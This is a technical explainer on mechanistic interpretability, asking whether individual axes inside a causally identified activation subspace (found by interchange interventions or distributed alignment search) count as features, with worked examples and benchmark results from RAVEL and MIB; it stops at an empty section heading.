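# Which directions inside a causally effective activation subspace count as features

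## Subspaces found by intervention, and the axes inside them

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. One standard experiment overwrites part of the network's internal state and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. If it does, the experiment shows that some region of the state, usually a linear subspace with several dimensions, carries a quantity that the network uses. Researchers often then treat particular directions in that region as features, the separate things the network represents. The experiment alone gives no reason to prefer those directions to others, and whether any other evidence does is a separate question.

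### Vectors, subspaces and coordinates

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers. At each layer and token position, it produces an activation vector, a list of *d* numbers that represents a point in *d*-dimensional space. The value of *d* is 768 in BERT, an early transformer language model, and 4,096 in Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023. Much of the work on transformers concerns the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

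A linear subspace is a flat slice of activation space through the origin, such as a line (one dimension) or a plane (two dimensions). A basis of a *k*-dimensional subspace is a set of *k* directions whose multiples can be added to reach any point in the subspace. Those multiples are the point's coordinates, and one basis direction together with its coordinate is an axis. Every subspace of two or more dimensions has infinitely many bases, even if we ignore differences in the lengths of their directions. For example, if a point in a plane has coordinates 3 and 1, turning the axes counterclockwise by 45 degrees changes its coordinates to 2.83 and −1.41. An invertible change of coordinates is called a reparameterization, and a rotation is a special case that keeps lengths and angles the same.

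Sometimes the architecture favours one basis, which is then called a privileged basis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hidden layer of a transformer's feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes have a role there that rotated axes would not. The residual stream has no comparable operation on single neurons, and a feature in it may lie along any direction.

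Researchers have no agreed definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any subspace and treats what the subspace means as a separate empirical question. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines features as the individual dimensions that remain after an invertible map, and describes the choice of unit as "hotly debated". If any subspace can be a feature, an eight-dimensional subspace that passes a causal test may already be one, without any need to identify axes inside it.

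The narrower and more common usage comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to one direction. In its strong form the hypothesis treats an activation vector as approximately a weighted sum,

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

where φᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and αᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature on input *x*. "Feature direction" below means one of these φᵢ.

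### Swapping part of an activation

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small three-layer network on hierarchical equality, a task psychologists use to study relational reasoning. The input is four objects, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, each represented by a random vector. The right answer is True if the objects match within both pairs, (*w*, *x*) and (*y*, *z*), or within neither, and False otherwise. For example, the answer is True for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) but False for (A, B, C, C). Training continued until the network made no errors, even on objects that were not in its training data.

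The network's perfect accuracy does not show how it computes its answers. A natural hypothesis is that it computes whether *w* = *x* and whether *y* = *z*, then compares the results. The corresponding causal model has two intermediate variables, *L* for the left pair and *R* for the right, and outputs True when *L* and *R* agree. An interchange intervention (many papers call it activation patching) tests the hypothesis in four steps.

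1. Run the network on a base input such as (A, A, B, B). Here *L* and *R* are both true and the answer is True.
2. Run it on a source input such as (C, D, E, E), where *L* is false, and store the activation vector at the layer under study.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the part of the layer that supposedly carries *L* with the stored values. Leave the rest alone and let the computation finish.
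4. Make the matching change in the causal model: set *L* to false and keep *R* true. The model's output is now False.

If the network's answer also flips to False, the swap counts as a success. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed over many base and source pairs. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, or roughly a faithful simplification of it, if interventions on the network always have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the causal model. Real networks rarely meet that standard exactly, so researchers report the accuracy.

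Step 3 assumes that someone knows which part of the layer carries *L*. Earlier studies looked for a group of neurons, and Geiger and colleagues built a two-neuron example to show how that search can miss a variable stored in a basis that doesn't line up with the neurons. The network computes "*p* and *q*". It takes *p* and *q* as 0 or 1, rotates the pair by 20 degrees to get two hidden numbers, adds these, subtracts 1.8, and answers True if the result is positive. For a base input with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, the hidden numbers are −0.34 and 0.94. For a source input with both equal to 1, they are 0.60 and 1.28. Setting *p* to 1 in the base input would make the answer True, but copying only the first hidden number from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers False. Rotating the hidden pair back by 20 degrees before the swap makes the first coordinate equal to *p*. The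 swap then gives 0.08, and the network answers True.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automates the search for such a rotation. The researcher freezes the network's weights and starts with an arbitrary *d* × *d* rotation matrix. For each pair of base and source inputs, the procedure rotates both activation vectors, replaces the first *k* coordinates of the base vector with those of the source, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent then adjusts only the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the causal model's prediction.

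*The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026), which looks for a subspace that encodes whether a phrase is metaphorical, uses a more compact notation. Let *U* be a matrix whose *k* columns are perpendicular directions of unit length that span the subspace. The swap is then

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + UU^{\top}\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

The matrix *UU*ᵀ is the projector onto the subspace: it keeps the part of a vector that lies inside and discards the remainder.

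The researcher chooses *k*. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) points out that the division of the rotated space into parts is assumed before DAS runs and stays fixed throughout. One common choice is to match *k* to the variable, as in *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), which sets *k* = 1 because its variables are binary. The equality network suggests some caution about that choice. *L* and *R* are binary too, yet in the first layer of a 16-neuron version, Geiger and colleagues reached an accuracy of 0.88 with one dimension per variable, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight, at which point the two variables fill the whole layer. (Each figure is the best of three runs, measured on training data.) The accuracies alone don't show whether the network spreads a binary value across that many dimensions or gradient descent just finds a larger subspace more easily.

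Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a later version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace, in *Interpretability at Scale*. It trains a movable boundary between the coordinates it swaps and those it leaves. They applied it to Alpaca, which was instructed to say yes only if a price fell between two given bounds. The hypothesis that the model checks the price against each bound separately scored at or above the model's own task accuracy of 85%, while hypotheses based on the midpoint or the whole interval reached at most about 72%.

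However *k* is chosen, the training loss measures the effect of moving all *k* coordinates together. DAS can separate the subspace for *L* from the subspace for *R* because some training examples swap one variable and not the other, but no training example moves one coordinate within the subspace for *L* while holding the others fixed. The basis enters the formula only through *UU*ᵀ, which does not change when *U* is rotated within the subspace. *Prior Directions* (2026) notes the same invariance for its own subspace edits. This is harmless when *k* is 1, because a line has only one direction, up to sign. When *k* is 2 or more, the columns that DAS returns are an arbitrary basis for the subspace, determined by where training started and stopped.

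High accuracy is better evidence about the subspace when controls score low. In the equality task, the rival hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object stayed near 0.5, which is chance, and the best search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60 for the two-equality hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained random networks. It failed on small ones, but accuracy began to rise once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. The search can exploit random structure in a wide enough layer, so held-out tests matter. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry digit in written-out addition, in two checkpoints of one model. The learned subspaces took up about half of all dimensions, but swapping them gave the predicted answer on only 1.6% and 12.5%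 of held-out problems. A causally identified subspace is a real finding where the swap works, and questions about its axes arise only in those cases.

Such a subspace can still have parts that the original test did not reveal. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found a 256-dimensional subspace that seemed to carry whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Its interchange accuracy was 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace and split it into one part for each word's identity, with 98% accuracy. The subspace therefore stored the identities of the two words rather than the entailment relation between them. The same attempt on the equality network reached only 51%, so there the relation does seem to be stored without the objects. The BERT result is good evidence that a causal subspace can have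 internal structure worth finding. But the second rotation required a new hypothesis about what to look for, and it produced two smaller subspaces whose axes could still be chosen freely.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The number of features may also exceed the number of dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network with *d* dimensions encodes many more than *d* features by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This would explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A basis of a *k*-dimensional subspace has exactly *k* members, so if superposition holds inside a causal subspace, no basis can list all the features, and the search has to be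 for more than *k* directions.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for finding such a list. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds *h* as a sum of learned directions weighted by those coefficients. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1,$$

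the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. No causal model of any task enters into it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) follows common practice in calling the decoder's weights "feature directions". Unlike DAS, an SAE does commit itself to individual directions, because a rotation would generally turn a code with few nonzero entries into one with many. The commitment is only as good as the assumption that the network's own features are sparse. As Joshi and colleagues put it, a trained SAE describes one sparse basis without establishing that it is the only one, and a different random seed can produce a substantially different dictionary. When Mueller and colleagues compared methods on their ability to locate causal variables, DAS did best and SAE features did no better than plain neurons. So the method with the stronger causal credentials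 is silent about axes, and the one that names axes has weaker causal support.

### What people want from an axis

People want to name individual axes, typically by collecting the inputs on which a coordinate is largest and describing what those inputs have in common. They also want to use the projection φᵀ*h* onto an axis φ to measure how strongly a concept is present, for instance in a monitor for some kind of behaviour. And they want to steer the output by adding a multiple of φ to the activation.

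All of this requires the right direction, not just the right subspace. Suppose the plane with the point (3, 1) had one axis for plural and one for past tense. After the 45-degree turn, each new axis mixes number with tense. The coordinate 2.83 then measures neither property alone, an annotator would struggle to name it, and steering along its axis would change both. But swapping the whole plane works equally well with either pair of axes.

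Evidence can't fix axes in every respect. In the causal inference terms that Joshi and colleagues bring to interpretability, evidence identifies a quantity up to an equivalence class, the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. For axes, the smallest realistic class contains all the versions that differ only in order, sign and scale. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains why for independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals. Multiplying a component by a constant and dividing its direction by the same constant leaves the data unchanged. The same freedom would let SAE training reduce the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every direction, so designers usually hold the directions at unit length. The order is also arbitrary, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.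 *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) applies the same standard, identification up to order, sign and scale, to concept directions in the embeddings of trained networks.

Extra assumptions can sometimes remove these remaining ambiguities. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) describes a model in which a known form of causal order among the variables fixes their labels and scales. Finding a subspace by swapping doesn't provide such an order, but little is lost without one. Reversing the sign of an axis for plural gives an axis for singular, and changing the units only means that the person steering has to use a different multiplier.

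Rotations are different because they mix the axes. They form a continuous family with 28 free parameters in eight dimensions and 32,640 in the 256-dimensional BERT subspace. Identifying the axes up to permutation, sign and scale would remove all of this freedom, but a successful swap of the whole subspace works equally well in any rotated basis. Something beyond the swap would be needed to single out one basis as the right one.

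## Why moving the whole subspace cannot choose its axes

In the swap formula from the previous section, the basis matters only through the projector *UU*ᵀ, where the columns of *U* are the basis directions. One line of algebra proves that rotating the basis leaves this projector unchanged. Every other basis of perpendicular unit directions for the same subspace has the form *UR*, where *R* is a *k* × *k* rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Since *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix,

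$$(UR)(UR)^{\top} = URR^{\top}U^{\top} = UU^{\top}.$$

Both bases therefore lead to exactly the same activation vector after the swap, so everything the network computes from that vector is also the same. Testing more inputs or measuring the output more finely wouldn't distinguish the bases.

Suppose a three-dimensional activation is (1, 2, 5) on the base input and (4, 0, 7) on the source input, and the subspace is the first two coordinates. Replacing the base's first two coordinates with the source's gives (4, 0, 5). If we rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, so that they point along (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), the base's coordinates in the subspace become (2.12, 0.71) and the source's become (2.83, −2.83). Replacing the base's pair with the source's and converting back to the original axes gives (4, 0, 5) again.

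Swapping only the first coordinate gives different results in the two bases. In the standard basis, the result is (4, 2, 5). In the rotated basis, we take 2.83 from the source and keep 0.71 from the base, which gives (1.5, 2.5, 5). If the next layer outputs True whenever the first number exceeds 3, the full swap changes its output from False to True in either basis, but the single-axis swap does so only in the standard one. Some criteria for choosing axes use single-axis effects because they depend on the basis, while the effect of swapping the whole subspace does not. But a difference between two bases still doesn't show which of them, if either, the network uses.

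### Any invertible change of coordinates

The proof extends well beyond rotations. Split an activation vector into its *k* coordinates inside the subspace, *c* = *U*ᵀ*h*, and the remainder outside it. The swap keeps the base's remainder and replaces *c*_base with *c*_source. Now describe the inside part by new coordinates *u* = *g*(*c*), where *g* is any invertible map from *k* numbers to *k* numbers. Swapping in the new coordinates means overwriting *u*_base with *g*(*c*_source) and converting back, which gives

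$$g^{-1}\big(g(c_{\text{source}})\big) = c_{\text{source}}.$$

This is the original swap. The map *g* may stretch the axes, tilt them towards each other or bend them. In a plane, for example, it could replace (*c*₁, *c*₂) with (*c*₁ + *c*₂³, *c*₂).

Ablating the whole subspace, which removes its contribution instead of swapping it, sets *c* to zero. In the new coordinates, this means setting *u* to *g*(0). If *g* is linear, *g*(0) is also zero, so setting every coordinate to zero is the same operation in every basis. A nonlinear *g* may send zero elsewhere, and then the researcher has to convert the target value along with the coordinates. Mean ablation, which overwrites the coordinates with their averages over a dataset, also needs this conversion when *g* is nonlinear. For example, if a coordinate takes the values 0 and 2 equally often, its mean is 1. The mean of the cubed values is 4,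 which converts back to about 1.59. To reproduce the original ablation, the researcher has to set the cubed coordinate to 1 instead of 4.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved a converse in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They divided a representation into blocks of coordinates, assigned one concept to each block, and considered only interventions that set whole blocks. Invertible changes inside the blocks, optionally followed by a reordering of the coordinates, preserve every causal abstraction of this form, while any other invertible transformation breaks at least one.

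Their example of a damaging transformation has two binary variables, each in its own block. It replaces *x*₁ with *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. Setting *x*₁ to 0 then means copying the second new variable into the first, so the intervention no longer sets anything to a fixed value. Recovering *x*₁ also requires both new variables. Zaghw and colleagues show a case where an abstraction survives mixing because the added bit cancels out, but this is not guaranteed in general.

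So when every intervention sets whole blocks, the boundary between two blocks has causal content that the axes inside a block lack. That condition is an assumption of the theorem, and it excludes the interventions that might give the inner axes meaning, so it can't be used to argue that those axes are meaningless.

### Reading along an axis and writing along it

With perpendicular axes of unit length, the same vector φ serves both to steer and to measure. Once the axes are no longer perpendicular, these jobs need different vectors. Let *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ be any basis of the subspace. For each axis *i* there is exactly one vector *a*ᵢ in the subspace for which *a*ᵢᵀ*b*ᵢ = 1 and *a*ᵢᵀ*b*ⱼ = 0 for every other axis *j*. The coordinate along axis *i* is *a*ᵢᵀ*h*, and swapping that coordinate alone gives

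$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + b_i\,a_i^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

Here *b*ᵢ is the writing direction and *a*ᵢ is the reading direction. If an invertible matrix *M* changes the basis from *B* to *BM*, the reading directions, written as rows, change by *M*⁻¹. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so a rotation changes both kinds of direction in the same way and they stay equal. Other linear changes generally make them differ.

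The reading direction of one axis also depends on all the other axes. If we keep the first axis in the example above at (1, 0) but change the second from (0, 1) to (1, 1), reaching the base's point (1, 2) takes −1 of the first axis and 2 of the second. The first coordinate is now *h*₁ − *h*₂ even though the first axis hasn't changed, so swapping that coordinate alone gives a third answer.

| Axes of the plane | Both coordinates swapped | First coordinate swapped |
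|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 0, 5) | (4, 2, 5) |
| The same, turned by 45 degrees | (4, 0, 5) | (1.5, 2.5, 5) |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (4, 0, 5) | (6, 2, 5) |

This matters when a steering vector is used as a monitor. On the base, the projection onto (1, 0) is 1, but the coordinate along that axis in the last basis is −1. The projection also rises whenever the second variable does. "The direction of a feature" can therefore mean either the vector to add or the vector to measure with, and measuring correctly requires knowing the other axes. SAEs have separate weights for measuring features (the encoder) and adding them (the decoder).

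Measurements that use all the coordinates don't have this problem. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that after rotating the coordinates by *Q*, we can replace a linear reader *a* of the full vector with *Q*ᵀ*a*, which makes the same predictions. We can't do this for a reader limited to a few coordinates, because information that was in one coordinate may now be spread over many.

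They use this to explain one of their results. They trained language models on their own output for five generations and fine-tuned an SAE on each new model. Reconstruction largely recovered. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, classifiers that used all the SAE's coefficients also recovered, but classifiers that used only the top few stayed worse. A preserved subspace with shuffled coordinates would produce this pattern. However, the algebra is for a linear autoencoder, and an SAE is nonlinear. The results for a second model, Gemma-2-2B, also varied from layer to layer.

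The reading and writing directions of an axis may belong to unrelated mechanisms. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. An added neuron records the subject's gender as −1 or +1 but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Suppose we swap activations along a line at 45 degrees to both this neuron's axis and the direction that controls the verb's number. The base sentence is about a man and the source about a woman, both singular, so their activations differ by 2 on the gender neuron and by 0 on number. Projecting that difference onto the diagonal line changes each by 1. The swap therefore pushes the verb towards the plural because of the subject's gender, which the model never uses to choose the verb's number.

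A rotation moves number furthest at 45 degrees, but a general linear map can move it further. It can read gender alone and write along (1, *t*), which moves number by 2*t* for any *t*. Sutter and colleagues report that DAS found such "parasite features" in experiments on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their definition requires the two directions to be causally independent, but they acknowledge using this term informally, so it may be hard to tell whether a given feature in a real network is a parasite. But in the thought experiment, it is clear enough that the successful swap doesn't reveal a variable the model uses, even though the subspace has only one dimension and therefore no choice of axes.

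### Several places for the same algorithm

The invariance proof takes the subspace as given. A separate problem is that several subspaces may pass the same causal test. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats this non-uniqueness as a general property of the alignment between a given network and a given high-level model.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, and wrote two algorithms that build XOR from simpler logic gates. They searched over ways of assigning the intermediate gates to groups of neurons, including which activation values count as 0 and which as 1. They considered an assignment perfect if every interchange intervention gave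 the predicted output. After removing redundant cases, they had 159 perfect assignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

They also tried the opposite strategy, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves and then interpreting the neurons in each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

Among networks with at least one perfect assignment, the median number rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect assignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of perfect assignments, but going beyond four gates made no significant further difference.

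Méloux and colleagues use "subspace" to mean a set of neurons, so their counts don't measure the freedom to rotate axes. Overwriting two different groups of neurons generally produces different activation vectors that happen to lead to the same output on the inputs tested. A new input or a second task might separate the groups, and the drop in the multi-gate experiment is consistent with this. No new input can separate two bases of the same subspace. Nobody knows how the counts would behave in a large language model, where the possibilities can't be enumerated.

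### Alignment maps that bend the whole space

The map *g* above acted only on the coordinates of a subspace that was already fixed. A search could instead apply a nonlinear map to the entire activation space and then pick coordinates to swap. That map would change the intervention itself, because the swapped coordinates may follow curved surfaces that no linear subspace matches. Geiger and colleagues' definition of distributed interventions allows any invertible function in this role, although their search used only rotations.

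*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with this much freedom the test becomes empty. The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. At every layer, different inputs produce different activation vectors.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
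5. The network solves the task.

Then for any algorithm that solves the same task, some invertible map makes every swap produce the output the algorithm predicts, provided the swapped values come from real inputs. Roughly speaking, the map can work as a lookup table. Each activation vector identifies the input that produced it, which is enough to determine the algorithm's output after a swap. The map can then send the result of the swap to an activation vector that produces that output.

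Experiments in the same paper replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network. On the equality task from the previous section, rotations became much less accurate in the third layer, while the reversible network stayed near perfect in all three layers. It also exceeded 80% accuracy in a network with random weights that had never learned the task.

A second set of experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob found a key. Bob gave it to" with the right name, and the variable to swap was the order of the names. The nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size. The largest model only began to solve the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every checkpoint. The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, roughly followed the model's own performance.

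The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but it does not guarantee that a map learned from limited data will work on new inputs. The learned map did badly when the training and test sentences had no names in common. Testing on genuinely new material therefore offers some protection, but the ordinary held-out tests in these experiments did not expose the problem.

The usual remedy is to restrict the search to linear maps. This has some empirical support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. The restriction rules out lookup tables that depend on curvature, but it doesn't determine a basis inside the subspace, because it still allows linear changes of coordinates.

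### Variables learned without a hypothesis

In all these cases, someone proposed the high-level variables in advance. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) tries to learn them from measurements instead, and the same freedom arises. It assumes that many low-level variables, such as neurons, influence one another only through a few hidden factors. One function computes each factor *Z* from the neurons that feed it, and other functions compute later neurons from the factors.

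Their lemma on reparameterization symmetry allows any invertible map ρ on the values of each factor. We replace the function *F* that computes the factor with ρ⁻¹ ∘ *F*, and every neuron that depends on the factor applies ρ before using it. The two changes cancel, as *g*⁻¹ and *g* did, so the neurons behave identically, with or without interventions on them. If a factor is a single number, ρ can only stretch, reverse or otherwise relabel its scale, but if its value is a vector, ρ can be any rotation or any nonlinear change of coordinates.

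The lemma applies a separate map to each factor, but it doesn't prove that mixing different factors is impossible. To rule out mixing, Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has "anchors", meaning at least one neuron that feeds this factor and no other, and at least one that depends on this factor and no other. Given the graph of influences among the neurons, the connections to the factors are then unique up to the order of the factors. If each factor is also a weighted sum of its input neurons plus a constant, its values are unique up to a change of scale and a shift.

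They tested this on simulated systems with known factors, scoring recovery by the average correlation between matched true and learned factors, where 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.83 across 13 settings where the theory predicts recovery up to scale and shift. In one setting with 64 variables and six factors, the score was 0.93, and it fell to 0.64 when they randomly rotated the learned factors. So in that setting the method had found something close to the true axes, not just the space they span. The drop was much smaller in a setting with 16 variables and three factors, from 0.73 to 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across the five graphs tested.

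All the simulated systems were built to have anchors. Saulus and colleagues consider anchors plausible in large networks, where some neurons may contribute to only one concept. However, superposition would make such neurons harder to find.

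## Interventions on one axis at a time

Swapping a whole subspace has the same effect in every basis, but the effect of changing a single coordinate depends on the basis. One could therefore choose the basis in which changing any one coordinate affects only one downstream quantity. If one axis changed only the number of a verb and another only its tense, most people would accept them as two features. But someone has to list the downstream quantities before applying this criterion.

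### The effect matrix

Let *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ be the writing directions of a basis and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ the outputs of interest. The effect matrix has a row for each axis and a column for each output, with entries

$$E_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\,y_j(h + b_i) - y_j(h)\,\big].$$

Each entry is the average change in output *j* when coordinate *i* rises by one unit and the other coordinates stay fixed. If the outputs are answers instead of numbers, the entry can be the rate at which swapping coordinate *i* changes answer *j*.

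Suppose two outputs depend linearly on two axes through a diagonal matrix with no zeros on the diagonal. Within the plane of the two axes, only movement along the first axis leaves *y*₂ unchanged, and only movement along the second leaves *y*₁ unchanged. So for these outputs, the matrix determines both writing directions up to order, sign and scale, and the reading directions follow from them.

A block-diagonal matrix determines less than a diagonal one, because it separates planes but not the axes within them. If axes 1 and 2 move only outputs 1 and 2, while axes 3 and 4 move only outputs 3 and 4, the boundary between the two planes is real relative to those outputs. But mixing axes 1 and 2 with each other in any way preserves the pattern.

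The averages can also hide an effect, since an axis that raises an output on half the inputs and lowers it equally on the rest gets an entry of zero. Moving one coordinate by itself may produce a combination of values that no input produces, for example when the values lie on a circle.

### Facts about cities, verbs and laureates

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether interpretability methods can change one fact in a language model without disturbing related facts. Their benchmark covers five entity types and 23 attributes.

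| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | Country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | Award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender |
| Verb | 986 | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular |
| Physical object | 563 | Biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

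Suppose a method proposes a subspace for "continent". The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Copying the subspace's values from the Tokyo prompt into the Paris prompt should change the answer from Europe to Asia. Copying the same values into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French.

The Cause score is the share of swaps that give the source's value for the target attribute. The Iso score is the share of swaps that leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about another attribute, averaged over the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the mean of the two.

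Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Huang and colleagues added a multi-task version that trains for both. For a target attribute *A* from a set 𝒜, it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cause}}(A) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A} L_{\text{iso}}(A^*),$$

where the first term penalises a failure to change the target and the others penalise changes elsewhere.

The benchmark experiments used Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, and intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. They used a subset of entities and prompts on which the model was accurate. One test used entities absent from training, and the other used new prompt wordings.

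| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variance) | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Learned mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Learned mask, multi-task | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A method that changed nothing would score near 100 on Iso and near 0 on Cause, for an overall score of about 50. On average, the SAE features did no better than this baseline, although the SAE also has reconstruction error, which the rotations and masks do not.

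Splitting the score in two shows where the improvement from multi-task training comes from. These are the results for cities the methods had not seen:

| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | Multi-task: Cause | Multi-task: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
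| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Timezone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

With multi-task DAS, every attribute was better isolated but harder to change. This was most extreme for new verbs, where the average Iso was 90.2 and the average Cause was 8.8, so the method isolated the attributes mostly by hardly affecting them. Ordinary DAS changed the past tense 92.0% of the time, but its Iso was only 11.9. This isn't very surprising, since a past tense such as "expanded" nearly identifies the whole verb.

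Huang and colleagues also plotted an effect matrix showing how often each city subspace (row) changes each attribute (column). With ordinary DAS, swapping the continent subspace changed the timezone 62% of the time. (Many timezone names begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai".) Multi-task training made most of the off-diagonal entries small, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The averages in the table above partly hide this, because a latitude subspace that always changed longitude and no other attribute would still have an Iso of 80.

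One possible reason is that the model computes a city's language partly from its country. Changing the country should then change the language too, so we shouldn't expect a diagonal matrix even from the correct axes. Another possible reason is that the two attributes share directions in the residual stream. The scores don't distinguish these cases.

RAVEL also tests blocks rather than single axes. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096, and the larger ones worked better for most attributes. Each swap uses the projector onto the subspace, so the axes inside it remain arbitrary. The team also trained each attribute's subspace separately, and nothing prevents two subspaces from overlapping, so the rows of the matrix need not come from one basis.

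### Smaller blocks and ready-made axes

Splitting a subspace requires intervening on its parts. Geiger and colleagues did this with BERT's apparent entailment subspace and found two word identities inside it. The split worked about equally well whether the original subspace had 64, 128 or 256 dimensions.

The network has only one output here, so the experimenter has to vary the inputs. Suppose the base pair is "dog" and "mammal" and the source pair is "animal" and "organism". In both, the first word entails the second, so swapping a variable that records only entailment should not change the output. Swapping just the first word gives "animal" and "mammal", where the entailment fails. An experimenter can therefore use a single output to find structure inside a subspace by recombining the subspace's parts, given a prediction for each combination.

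We can test whether some set of ready-made axes, such as neurons or SAE features, matches a variable. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to pick the best set from each basis and compared the results with DAS, which learns its own subspace. They used part of RAVEL and several other tasks. In one task, the model answers multiple-choice questions, and the variable is the position of the right answer rather than its letter. Changing the order of the options, the letters or both makes the two variables predict different outputs.

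The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted result in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model, at each method's best layer.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 93 |
| Mask over neurons | 71 | 65 | 58 | 84 |
| Mask over principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 81 |
| Mask over SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 65 |
| Whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 77 |

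In the RAVEL columns, half the prompts test the attribute being swapped and half test another, so a score near 50 means little. The SAE features did about as well as neurons on continent and language, but clearly worse on country and answer position. On answer position, they also did worse than swapping everything. The ranking was similar on Llama-3.1 8B, where DAS scored 91 on answer position, neurons 73 and SAE features 65.

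DAS had an advantage because it trained its directions on the quantity being measured. The comparison between neurons and SAE features is fairer, since both used the same kind of mask. If each SAE feature were one of the network's own variables, or part of only one, a mask should have been able to select the right features. The SAEs may still have found real features that don't correspond to the variables people chose for the benchmark.

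### What one SAE feature does downstream

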